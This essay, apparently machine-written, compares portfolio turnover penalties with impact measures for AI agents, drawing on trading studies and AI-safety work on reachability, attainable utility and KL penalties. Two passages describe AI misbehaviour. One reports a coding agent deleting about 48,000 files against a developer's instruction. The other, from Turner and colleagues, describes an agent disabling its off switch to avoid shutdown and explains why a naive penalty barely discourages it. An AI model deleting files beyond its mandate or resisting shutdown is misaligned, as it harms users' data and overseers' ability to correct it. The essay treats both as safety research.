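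This version is the most informative of the three because it shows what one would have to believe. But that belief is an assumption of the theorem, which holds for any w0, including a portfolio picked at random.

Investors who chose their holdings by optimising last month have one reason to expect them to be near the optimum, but those holdings also contain last month's errors. Suppose an investor buys the optimum estimated from 120 months of returns and re-estimates it a month later, while the true optimum stays the same. The two estimates share 119 months of data, so averaging them removes only 0.4% of the error variance, compared with half if their errors were unrelated. The loss formula treats the status quo as fixed in advance, so it overstates the benefit here. A very strong penalty can still help because, when applied every month, it averages many past estimates and brings in returns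 from before the current window. With s = 0.99, the average age of those estimates is more than eight years.

### Saved costs and reduced error in the evidence

Backtests usually report returns after trading costs. A penalty can raise these returns by making the investor trade less, by improving the portfolio, or both. Ledoit and Wolf (2025), in *Markowitz portfolios under transaction costs*, warn that costs "muddy the waters" when judging the quality of estimates, because a less precise estimator can win by causing fewer trades. Kourtis (2015) found that several strategies known to beat an equally weighted portfolio before costs fell far behind it after costs. In currency markets, Maurer, Pezzo and Taylor (2019), in *Importance of Transaction Costs for Asset Allocations in FX Markets*, found that taking costs into account significantly improved Sharpe ratios after costs but left performance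 before costs unchanged, so the whole gain came from lower trading costs.

Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel used four datasets of US stock portfolios from 1963 to 2013, grouped by industry or by size and value, and a fifth dataset of 25 randomly chosen stocks. Each month they estimated returns and covariances from the previous 120 months, and they charged every strategy 0.5% of the amount it traded. They compared portfolios that ignored this cost, portfolios that used it as the penalty, and portfolios with a calibrated penalty. They calibrated the penalty by choosing a limit on monthly trading, from zero to 10% of the portfolio. To choose it, they split the 120 months into ten blocks, held out each block in turn, and picked the limit that gave the lowest variance on the held-out returns. With short sales allowed, the portfolios that ignored costs traded between 16% and 6,479% a month, so every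 limit the calibration could choose pulled strongly toward the existing holdings.

Using the real cost as the penalty worked badly. Minimum-variance portfolios almost stopped trading in four of the five datasets, and their Sharpe ratios fell in four. Mean-variance portfolios, which also rely on noisy estimates of average returns, still had monthly turnover of 528% and 1,634% in two datasets. The same penalty was too strong for minimum-variance portfolios and too weak for mean-variance ones, as one would expect if the right strength depends on how noisy the estimates are.

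With short sales allowed, the calibrated quadratic penalty raised the Sharpe ratio of minimum-variance portfolios by 5% to 101% in four datasets and left it unchanged in the fifth. Three of the improvements were statistically significant at the 10% level. The quadratic penalty also beat the calibrated proportional penalty in four of the five datasets, even though the investor paid proportional costs.

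The study reports turnover as well, which allows a rough split of these gains. Adding 0.5% of the turnover back to the average return gives a Sharpe ratio before costs. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for portfolios that allow short sales, first ignoring costs and then with the calibrated quadratic penalty:

| Dataset | Minimum variance, after costs | Minimum variance, before costs | Mean-variance, after costs | Mean-variance, before costs |
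|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 industries | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.07 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.26 |
| 48 industries | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.21 → 0.24 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| 6 size and value groups | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.25 |
| 25 size and value groups | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.42 → 0.38 | −0.01 → 0.05 | 0.32 → 0.05 |
| 25 stocks | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.40 | −0.01 → 0.12 | 0.05 → 0.12 |

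After trading costs, the penalty helps in almost all of the ten comparisons. Before costs, it clearly helps in three, hurts in four and makes little difference in the rest. The clearest case of reduced error is the mean-variance portfolio of 10 industries, where about three fifths of the gain remains before costs and monthly volatility falls from 7.3% to 4.4%. For the minimum-variance portfolio of 25 size and value groups, the whole gain comes from lower trading costs, and the portfolio performs slightly worse before costs.

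The mean-variance portfolio of the same 25 groups did much worse before costs. Its variance rose more than elevenfold under the penalty, with extreme returns in a few months. A limit on trading also keeps investors in a bad portfolio once they hold one, which may be what happened here.

The volatility of minimum-variance portfolios is a clearer test than Sharpe ratios. If the covariance estimates were exact, the unpenalised portfolio would have the lowest possible volatility, and a penalty could only raise it. A fall in volatility therefore means the penalty has offset some estimation error.

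In Hautsch and Voigt's main test, volatility instead rose slightly under the penalty. It went from 16.0% to 16.7% a year with their model based on intraday prices, and from 16.1% to 16.8% with a second model based on daily prices. With the second model, the average return also rose, from −59% to 6.6% a year. Nearly all of the improvement in return came from lower trading costs. The investor gained little from reacting to every new estimate, since trading more than a hundred times as much lowered volatility by less than a percentage point.

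Hautsch and Voigt's experiment with all 308 stocks, which used quadratic costs and set expected returns to zero, gives stronger evidence of a correction. The penalty of one basis point that steadied the covariance matrix also raised the Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.21 to 0.51, and they attribute most of this gain to regularisation. The effect was much weaker when they used a shrinkage estimator that had already stabilised the matrix. At higher penalties the Sharpe ratio fell and then rose again, and they attribute the second rise to lower trading costs.

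Ledoit and Wolf provide the largest recent test. They followed the 1,000 largest eligible US stocks from 2000 to 2022 and rebalanced every 21 trading days. They regard a cost of 0.5% as long out of date and instead estimated a separate cost for each stock, with a median of 0.036%. That makes their results more informative about error, because saved costs are worth less. Their penalty was a multiple λ of the estimated trading cost. They applied it with a static covariance estimator, which weights the last 630 days equally, and with a dynamic one that gives recent days more weight. The minimum-variance portfolios had the following annual volatility and monthly turnover:

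| λ | Volatility, static | Turnover, static | Volatility, dynamic | Turnover, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.89% | 130% | 8.14% | 284% |
| 5 | 9.86% | 47% | 7.27% | 129% |
| 10 | 9.88% | 32% | 7.19% | 95% |
| 20 | 10.01% | 21% | 7.32% | 69% |
| 50 | 10.46% | 12% | 7.92% | 47% |

With the dynamic estimator, volatility falls by more than a tenth and then rises again as the penalty becomes too strong, as in the loss formula. Saved trading costs can't explain the fall, because Ledoit and Wolf spread each month's costs evenly over the following days, so the costs barely affect volatility. At λ = 7.5 the Sharpe ratio after costs was 1.07, against 0.94 without a penalty (p = 0.003 in a test for equal Sharpe ratios). They also found that as λ rose, the portfolios generally stayed closer to the existing holdings without moving closer to equal weights.

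With the static estimator, the penalty hardly changed volatility. The Sharpe ratio still rose from 0.68 to 0.78 at λ = 7.5, because the average return after costs increased by almost one percentage point a year. At the median cost, lower turnover accounts for about 0.4 points of that increase. The rest may be chance, since a minimum-variance portfolio doesn't use expected returns.

Overlapping data would explain why the two estimators respond so differently. The static estimator uses a 630-day window that moves forward 21 days between trades, so consecutive windows share 609 days and consecutive portfolios share most of their errors. Dynamic estimates depend more on the latest returns, so their errors change faster and averaging them with earlier estimates removes more noise.

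Ledoit and Wolf tested eight combinations of portfolio rule and covariance estimator, and six had higher Sharpe ratios at λ = 7.5. The other two did slightly worse. Both used the static estimator and limited short positions to 30% of wealth, which had already kept turnover fairly low.

Neither study found that the best penalty equals the real trading cost. Ledoit and Wolf report that no theory dictates the best penalty λ, and they chose 7.5 after seeing the results, so their gains may be somewhat overstated. They also report that performance changes little near the best value, so an investor needs only a roughly correct λ. In Hautsch and Voigt's experiment with quadratic costs, a penalty of 25 basis points gave the highest Sharpe ratios even when the cost they charged afterwards was much higher.

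## What counts as turnover for an AI agent

The results so far depend on the fact that a portfolio's holdings after a round of trading equal the holdings before it plus the trades. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (Boyd, Busseti and colleagues, 2017) models trading this way and defines turnover as half the sum of the absolute dollar values of the trades. An investor with $100,000 who sells $10,000 of one stock and buys $10,000 of another has a turnover of $10,000, or 10%.

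The holdings an investor chooses are also the state of the portfolio, and the payoff depends on them. A single distance, between the old holdings and the new ones, therefore measures how much the investor did, how much the portfolio changed and how much its prospects changed.

A small command from a software agent can have a very large effect. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer had asked the agent to test fixes on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them when it cleaned up. It deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

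Researchers have proposed at least five ways to measure how much an agent does or changes, and four cases show how they differ. In the deletion case, an agent permanently removes 48,000 files with one short command. In the editing case, an agent corrects a spelling mistake in each of 1,000 documents, and anyone can restore the earlier versions. In the valve case, an agent that controls a boiler valve leaves it 90% open, minute after minute, when the safe setting is 40%. In the email case, an agent sends a customer list to a stranger and can't recall it. Where a measure needs a reference state, this section uses what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which is one of several possible choices.

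### Change between successive actions

Control engineers have long penalised abrupt changes in how they run equipment. In model predictive control, a computer plans a series of inputs, such as valve settings, applies the first one and then plans again. Boyd and colleagues trace their own method for trading over several periods back to this technique. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs* (2026), which deals with oscillations in power grids, includes the usual penalty on changes in the input. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs* writes it in a form equivalent to

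(u_t − u_{t−1})ᵀ W (u_t − u_{t−1})

where u_t is the list of inputs at step t and the matrix W sets how much a change in each input counts. With one input and W = β/2, this is the quadratic turnover penalty, with the previous input as the status quo.

*A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) warns that penalising the size of an input can pull it toward zero and cause a lasting error. If a heater needs 40% power to keep a room at 20 degrees, a penalty on power leaves the room permanently too cold, but a penalty on changes in power stops acting once the power is steady.

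The one-dimensional result applies exactly if the action is a numerical setting and the payoff is quadratic in it. In the valve case, suppose the valve is at 90%, the estimated optimum is the safe setting of 40%, and β equals h. An agent that plans one step at a time moves the valve to 65%, then to 52.5%, halving the remaining distance each time. The agent incurs a penalty for making this correction and none for leaving the valve at 90%.

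The penalty's meaning also depends on what counts as the action. If an investor's action is the new holding, this penalty is on turnover. If the action is the trade, the penalty is on changes in the rate of trading, so an investor who sells $5,000 of stock every day is penalized only on the first day. The penalty also requires a record of the last action. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds the previous input to the system's state to keep this record. A portfolio doesn't need this addition, because the current holdings are already the record.

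The result doesn't apply to an agent that types commands, because there is no natural distance between listing a directory and deleting it. If every new command counts as a change of 1, a thousand edits receive 1,000 times the penalty for deleting the directory.

### Distance between states

A more direct approach is to measure what the action changed. Lindner and colleagues write most proposed impact measures in a general form. In the notation used here, the penalty is

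β · D(z, z0)

where z is the state after the action, z0 is the reference state and D is some measure of the difference between them. For states described by lists of numbers, control engineers often use a quadratic distance, (z − z0)ᵀ W (z − z0), which Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, applies to keep a system close to a planned path.

The one-dimensional result applies unchanged if the state is a single number, the payoff is quadratic in that number, and the agent can stop anywhere between z0 and the estimated optimum. The archive example met these conditions closely enough, since an agent can move 280 files instead of 350.

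An agent can't send half an email, however. It will send the email only if the estimated gain exceeds the penalty, so the penalty acts like the fixed charge on trading and makes the action less likely without making it smaller. Suppose sending the email would do 1 unit of harm, and the reward model's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Without a penalty, the agent sends the email 31% of the time. A penalty of 2 reduces this to 7%. But if sending the email would do 1 unit of good, the same penalty reduces the chance from 69% to 31%.

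The choice of D matters even more than the size of β. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing depending on how it is described. After Claude Code's accidental deletion, InternetUA reports, the index of the developer's Git repository, which stores versions of files, survived but the stored contents did not. Git could still list thousands of file names but had no data to restore the files from. A distance based on that list would have been close to zero, while a distance based on the files themselves would have been about 48,000.

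Physical measures of change are no better. *Low impact agency* (2023) considers measuring impact by the movement of large objects. By that measure, killing every human would be trivial compared with shifting a planet's orbit. A useful distance between states has to reflect that people care far more about some changes than others.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to avoid choosing what matters by tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

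the largest value of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

where V is a combination of values of all those quantities. They compare probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In their example, an AI's choice of breakfast for a capricious voter swings a close election, which they don't count as high impact. The method is meant to catch an AI that takes over large parts of the world. The loss of one developer's files would be unlikely to move any of those quantities noticeably.

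### Reachable states and attainable goals

Two other measures compare what remains possible after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with the difficulty of getting from one state to another. If N is the number of steps from state z to state y, then

Reach(z, y) = the highest average value of ρ^N that any policy can achieve

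Here ρ is a discount factor of at most 1. If ρ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. If ρ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can ever get to the state.

A simple penalty would be 1 − Reach(z, z0), the difficulty of returning to the reference state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all n possible states y:

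β · (1/n) Σ max(Reach(z0, y) − Reach(z, y), 0)

Because of the maximum, the agent incurs a penalty for states that have become harder to reach but gets no credit for those that have become easier.

With ρ = 1, the thousand edits incur no penalty because the agent can undo them. If ρ = 0.99 and one command undoes all the edits, every state is at most one step further away than before, so the penalty is at most 0.01β.

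Relative reachability treats permanent deletions very differently from a quadratic penalty. Suppose the agent can delete any of 48,000 files but not restore them, and the state records which files exist. Deleting one file rules out the half of all states in which that file exists, so the penalty is 0.5β. Deleting a second file raises the total to 0.75β, and deleting ten raises it to 0.999β. Deleting the other 47,990 then adds less than 0.001β. Relative reachability does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but in this example most of the penalty comes from the first few losses.

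This penalty levels off as a change takes more steps to undo, whereas a quadratic penalty rises by more with each further step. The shrinkage formula therefore doesn't carry over to irreversible changes. For short, reversible moves with ρ below 1, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps needed to undo them, so it acts like a proportional trading cost. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would also change how quickly the penalty levels off.

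Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Let Q_i(z, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state z and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

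β · Σ |Q_i(z, a) − Q_i(z, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(z, ∅)

The numerator is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator, one of the proposed scalings, turns this change into a share of the agent's total ability.

This formula resembles turnover, which also adds up absolute changes. An investor pays to buy as well as to sell, and this agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, which preserves its ability to pursue almost any goal. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to useful improvements, such as setting up a backup system.

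The auxiliary goals determine how much each change counts. If there is one goal per file, rewarding the agent for keeping that file available, deleting a fifth of the files carries a penalty of 0.2β, and each deletion adds the same amount however many came before. If the goals depend on some files more than others, deleting those files carries a larger penalty. The email carries no penalty if all the goals concern files, even though it may be the most harmful of the four actions.

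The one-dimensional result applies approximately. If the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals changes in proportion to x, the penalty is βc|x|, where c is the share of total ability that changes per unit of x. This penalty is proportional to |x|, so it creates a no-trade region. In the archive example, with θ̂ = 7, h = 2 and βc = 1, the agent moves 300 files instead of 350. The approximation fails when abilities change suddenly, for instance when the agent deletes the last copy of an important file.

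The penalty can also be too small when an action's effects are delayed. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step the agent stays on, and a reward one step later is worth 0.996 as much. Disabling the switch immediately makes the goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference before scaling is 1, but it would be about 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. One remedy is to compare what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after each choice. Without this remedy, a command that schedules a deletion for midnight could also receive almost no penalty, because the agent could still cancel the deletion.

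### Departure from a reference policy

The KL penalty, already common in training language models, compares ways of behaving. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, π0(a) is the probability under the reference policy and r(a) is the reward according to the reward model, the agent maximises

Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows when the agent favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

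π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(a), which gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π*(a))

The agent can't affect the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole sequences of states and actions.

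The penalty pulls the probabilities of the agent's actions toward those of the reference policy, but it doesn't limit how much a single action can change. If the reward model scores action A higher than action B by g, the odds of A over B are exp(g/β) times what they were under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy deletes a directory once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores the deletion 10 points above every alternative. The agent then deletes the directory 0.07% of the time with β = 5, 1.5% with β = 2, and 69% with β = 1. With β = 2, the agent has a 1.5% chance of deleting all 48,000 files, which is very different from deleting 1.5% of them.

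If the reference policy never deletes directories, the agent won't delete them, no matter how high the reward. But a trusted reference policy may well run a command that cleans up a test area. If it runs that command as often as the agent does, the KL penalty is zero, even when the test area contains pointers to the originals.

In one special case, the shrinkage formula does carry over exactly, at least on average. Suppose the action is a number x, the estimated payoff is quadratic as before, and the reference policy draws x from a bell curve with mean x0 and variance τ². Then π* is also a bell curve, and its mean is

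(1 − s)θ̂/h + s·x0, with s = (β/τ²)/(h + β/τ²)

This is the earlier formula with β/τ² in place of β. Suppose the reference policy sets the boiler valve at 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the optimum under the reward model is 60%. With h = 1 and β = 25, the agent's settings average 50%. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, the agent's settings would average 44% with the same β. The pull toward the reference policy therefore depends on how much that policy's settings vary as well as on β.

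Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence about which outputs are good. The Bayesian version of the trading-cost problem had the same structure, except that the investor chose the single most probable portfolio, while the agent samples its actions from the updated distribution. Its valve settings in the first example therefore still vary by about 3.5 points around 50%. Language models benefit from this variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfectly accurate.

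Small changes in action probabilities can also lead to large changes in states when an agent takes many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the reward model overemphasizes the cost of insulin. One policy's action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, and it was only more likely to give slightly less insulin, but the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

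Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, this is equivalent to comparing action probabilities. For an agent that takes many steps, the penalty is closer to a distance between states. But it still compares visit frequencies, so it also depends on which states and actions the reference policy already visits.

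### The closest match to financial turnover

The table gives the five measures for the four cases, before multiplying by β. Each new command counts as one change, and state distance is the number of files changed or created. Relative reachability uses ρ = 1 and treats each file as existing or not and the email as sent or unsent. Attainable utility uses 60,000 equally valuable goals, one per file. The reference policy deletes the directory 1 time in 10,000, makes each edit half the time, leaves the valve at 90% 1 time in 100 and sends the email half the time, while the agent always does these things.

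| Measure | Deletion | 1,000 edits | Valve left at 90% | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change between actions | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| State distance | 48,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | almost 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 9.2 | 693 | 4.6 per minute | 0.7 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. The KL penalty on the thousand edits is 75 times the penalty on the deletion, because many slightly unusual decisions together add more divergence than a single very unusual one. But KL divergence is the only measure here that penalizes leaving the valve at its dangerous setting, because the reference policy would usually have changed it. The three measures that use a reference state give zero because leaving the valve alone is the same as doing nothing. The penalty on changes between actions gives zero because the setting stays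 the same.

State distance is the closest match to financial turnover. It measures how far the agent has moved something from where it would otherwise have been, and the shrinkage formula holds exactly for it under the same conditions as for a portfolio. For a valve or a pump, a penalty on changes between actions matches turnover just as well, but only because the setting is both the agent's action and the quantity that matters.

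State distance has no equivalent of prices for comparing different kinds of change. Boyd and colleagues measure trades in dollars, so a trade of one expensive share can count as much as a trade of a hundred cheap ones. An agent has no comparable unit for working out how many spelling corrections equal one lost contract, or how either compares with a leaked customer list. Attainable utility preservation uses auxiliary goals in place of prices, but it doesn't penalize any change that those goals don't depend on.

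State distance also doesn't measure whether anyone can reverse the change. An investor who regrets a sale can usually buy the shares back at a similar trading cost, so there is little reason for a turnover measure to separate temporary changes from permanent ones. But a count of missing files penalizes moving 48,000 files to a recycle bin as much as erasing them.

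## Whether uncertainty about the objective justifies the penalty

An investor has to pay for trades, but an agent that moves files or opens a valve pays nothing unless its designers add a penalty. They need a reason to add one, and doubt about the agent's objective might supply it. In terms of the quadratic example, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has only an estimate of θ, the true gain per unit of its action.
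2. The gain from moving away from the status quo x0 is therefore uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with the distance moved.
3. Staying at x0 brings no gain and no loss relative to x0, whatever θ is.
4. An agent should accept a smaller expected gain in return for a more certain one.
5. The agent should therefore subtract a penalty that grows with its distance from x0.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the third is true by definition. But the conclusion also depends on the claim that an agent should give up expected gain for the sake of certainty, which is far from obvious.

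### Expected reward depends only on the average

Suppose an agent has weighed all its evidence correctly and thinks θ is equally likely to be 2 or 14. With h = 1 and x0 = 0, moving to 8 yields either −16 or 80, an average of 32. A penalty with β = 1 would make the agent stop at 4, which yields either 0 or 48, an average of 24. These averages equal the payoffs when θ is known to be 8, so an agent that maximises expected reward should still move to 8.

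The spread of θ drops out because the payoff θx − ½hx² is linear in θ, so averaging over the possible values of θ gives the payoff at the average θ. The payoff is also linear in the curvature h, so uncertainty about h drops out in the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about rewards that add up many features with uncertain weights. Planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, so the agent ignores the uncertainty its designers measured.

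### Raw estimates and optimistic choices

This objection applies to an agent whose average already combines the data with prior beliefs. A reward model fitted only to recorded choices gives an estimate without a prior, and a penalty can serve as one, as in the Bayesian version of the trading-cost problem.

That works only if people have reason to believe the status quo is near the best decision. If the owner's other archives each needed about 300 files moved, the agent should shrink its estimate toward 300 rather than toward zero. Designers who use both the prior and the penalty also count the same caution twice. If a prior has already halved an estimate of 8 to 4, a penalty with β = 1 halves the move again, to 2, and reduces the agent's expected payoff by a quarter.

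Choosing the option that looks best also favours overestimates, as it did for the investor with ten assets. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the archive example with balanced errors, the reward model predicts an average payoff of 6.25, but the agent obtains 1.75. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

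The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. In the email example, a penalty reduced the chance of a harmful action from 31% to 7%. If the agent has ten equally harmful actions to choose from, with independent errors, it takes one of them 97.5% of the time without the penalty and 50% of the time with it. A penalty large enough for one candidate action is therefore much too small for ten.

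Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods instead. An agent that knew that such actions were slightly harmful on average would lower all ten estimates accordingly, and the highest would no longer be inflated. The curse is a good reason to distrust raw estimates, but it doesn't show that the status quo is the right target for shrinkage.

### Uncertainty about what an action will do

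An agent that maximises expected reward does have a reason to hold back when it is unsure of the effects of its own actions. Economists call this the attenuation principle, and it goes back to William Brainard's work of 1967. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, explain it for a central bank that uses interest rates to steer inflation, but heating a room is a simpler example. Suppose an agent should warm the room by y degrees, and each unit of power x adds φ degrees. The agent knows only that φ has a mean of φ̄ and a variance of V_φ. If the loss is the square of the final error, the expected loss is

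(y − φ̄x)² + V_φx²

The second term is a quadratic penalty on x, and it appears even though the agent has no aversion to risk. The best decision is

x = φ̄²/(φ̄² + V_φ) × y/φ̄

where y/φ̄ is the amount of power the agent would use if it were sure of φ. If the room should be 6 degrees warmer, and each unit adds 1 degree on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent should use 4.8 units instead of 6. The room ends up 1.2 degrees too cold on average, but the expected squared error falls from 9 to 7.2.

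Uncertainty about the target does not call for a smaller action. If people want the room either 3 or 9 degrees warmer, with equal probability, the agent should behave just as if they wanted it 6 degrees warmer. Doubt about an objective is often uncertainty of this kind. An agent may know exactly what moving a file does but not how much anyone wants it moved. Brainard's formula therefore supports caution about unpredictable side effects, but not about unclear preferences.

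The pull is also toward the setting whose effects the agent understands best, which may not be the current one. For a central bank, that setting is the normal interest rate. In the valve case, an agent whose data came from years of operation near 40% would be drawn toward 40%, even with the valve now at 90%.

Some kinds of uncertainty justify stronger action. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found that uncertainty about a policy's own effect weakens the best response, but uncertainty about how the economy's state carries over into the next period strengthens it. Dupraz and colleagues report that the best policy is also usually more aggressive in models where a central bank prepares for the worst case. In one of these models, the bank fears what will happen to output and inflation if it fails to keep up with changing conditions, so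 a penalty on movement would be the wrong precaution.

Caution can also backfire when others anticipate it. Suppose Brainard's formula tells a bank to make 80% of the response it would make under certainty. If a shock surprises everyone, inflation misses its target by 20% of what the shock would have caused without a response. But Dupraz and colleagues show that if businesses and households see the shock coming, they also foresee the timid response, and their inflation expectations shift. The bank then has to move interest rates as far as a bold bank would, and inflation still misses its target by 25%. Similarly, users who learn that an agent goes half as far as they ask could start asking for twice as much.

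### Aversion to an uncertain gain

Designers may still want an agent to give up some expected reward for certainty. The reward may be a rough score that understates how bad the worst outcomes are, or the designers may expect to withdraw any system that leaves its users worse off than before. But if the reward already reflects these concerns, adding risk aversion would count them twice.

Let θ have a mean of θ̂ and a variance of V, given what the agent knows. Moving from x0 to x changes the true payoff by

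θ(x − x0) − ½h(x² − x0²)

Only the first term is uncertain, and its variance is V(x − x0)². Markowitz's investor subtracts half of their risk aversion times the variance of their return. An agent with an aversion of ρ to variance in its gain would likewise maximise

θ̂(x − x0) − ½h(x² − x0²) − ½ρV(x − x0)²

The last term is the quadratic turnover penalty, with β = ρV. Unlike a trading cost, this penalty comes from uncertainty about the objective and grows in proportion to that uncertainty.

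It also scales with noise as a statistical correction should. Since v equals V/h², the coefficient that minimises expected loss, hv/d², equals V/(hd²). Both coefficients double when V doubles, and they coincide if ρ = 1/(hd²). In the archive example, the matching ρ is 0.125. In the disordered archive, where the agent should move ten times as many files, it is a hundredth of that. But ρ describes how much the designers dislike uncertainty, and there is no reason for that to depend on how good the status quo is.

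A penalty also prevents only some of the moves that make things worse. Take h = 1, a true optimum 2 units above x0, and an estimate with a standard deviation of 2. Without a penalty, the agent ends up worse off than at x0 in 32% of cases. In half of those it moves the wrong way, and in the other half it overshoots the optimum by more than 2 units. Halving every move eliminates almost all of the harmful overshooting, but the agent still moves the wrong way 16% of the time. A stronger penalty makes wrong-way moves smaller but no less frequent, unless it stops the agent from moving at all.

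### Where the reward is zero

The derivation assumes that the agent dislikes variance in its gain over the status quo, x0. An agent could instead dislike variance in its total payoff, θx − ½hx². That variance is Vx², so the penalty becomes ½ρVx² and pulls the action toward zero rather than x0. Suppose θ̂ = 8, h = 1, ρV = 1 and x0 = 6, so that the estimated optimum is 8. An agent averse to variance in its gain moves from 6 to 7, while one averse to variance in its total payoff moves to 4, away from the estimated optimum.

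The zero point of an agent's reward often depends on an arbitrary choice of wording. Suppose a reward model awards an uncertain number of points for each percentage point that the valve is open. The total is then certain only when the valve is shut, so an agent averse to variance in the total favors shutting it. If the model instead deducts the same number of points for each percentage point that the valve is closed, the total is certain only when the valve is fully open, and the same aversion favors opening it. The two totals differ by an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does, and measuring the gain from x0 cancels that amount.

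The difference matters for real reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten of them on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For reasoning questions, the variance of the preferred answer's score averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores averaged only 0.09. The scores themselves therefore varied from model to model, while the gap hardly changed. For chat questions, the two figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the gap also varied considerably.

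Cash gives an investor a natural zero point because its return is known. An investor who holds a risky asset bears its risk whether or not they trade, so they have good reason to care about the variance of their total holdings, which pulls them toward cash. This is why it was hard to justify the worst-case version of a trading cost, which applies the investor's doubt only to the trade. An agent whose reward has no natural zero has a better reason to consider only the change.

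Measuring the penalty from x0 treats the status quo as safe, which it may not be. If the current setting is harmful for some plausible values of θ, leaving it alone is also risky. The penalty omits that risk because it counts only the uncertainty that the agent adds. This suits designers who mainly want to hold the agent responsible for what it changes, but it is harder to defend if they care only about outcomes.

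### Features that the designer never considered

Inverse reward design shows how an agent could learn which parts of its objective to doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about the true one, gathered in the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true payoff in training)

where the payoff is what the agent would earn, under the true reward, by following the written reward in the training environment. The number k expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Two true rewards that would have made the written reward work equally well in training remain equally plausible afterwards.

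"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass, and writes a reward for a training map of dirt and grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. Because the training map had no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward contains no information about how the designer values lava. The robot can therefore be fairly sure about the value of dirt and grass but very unsure about lava.

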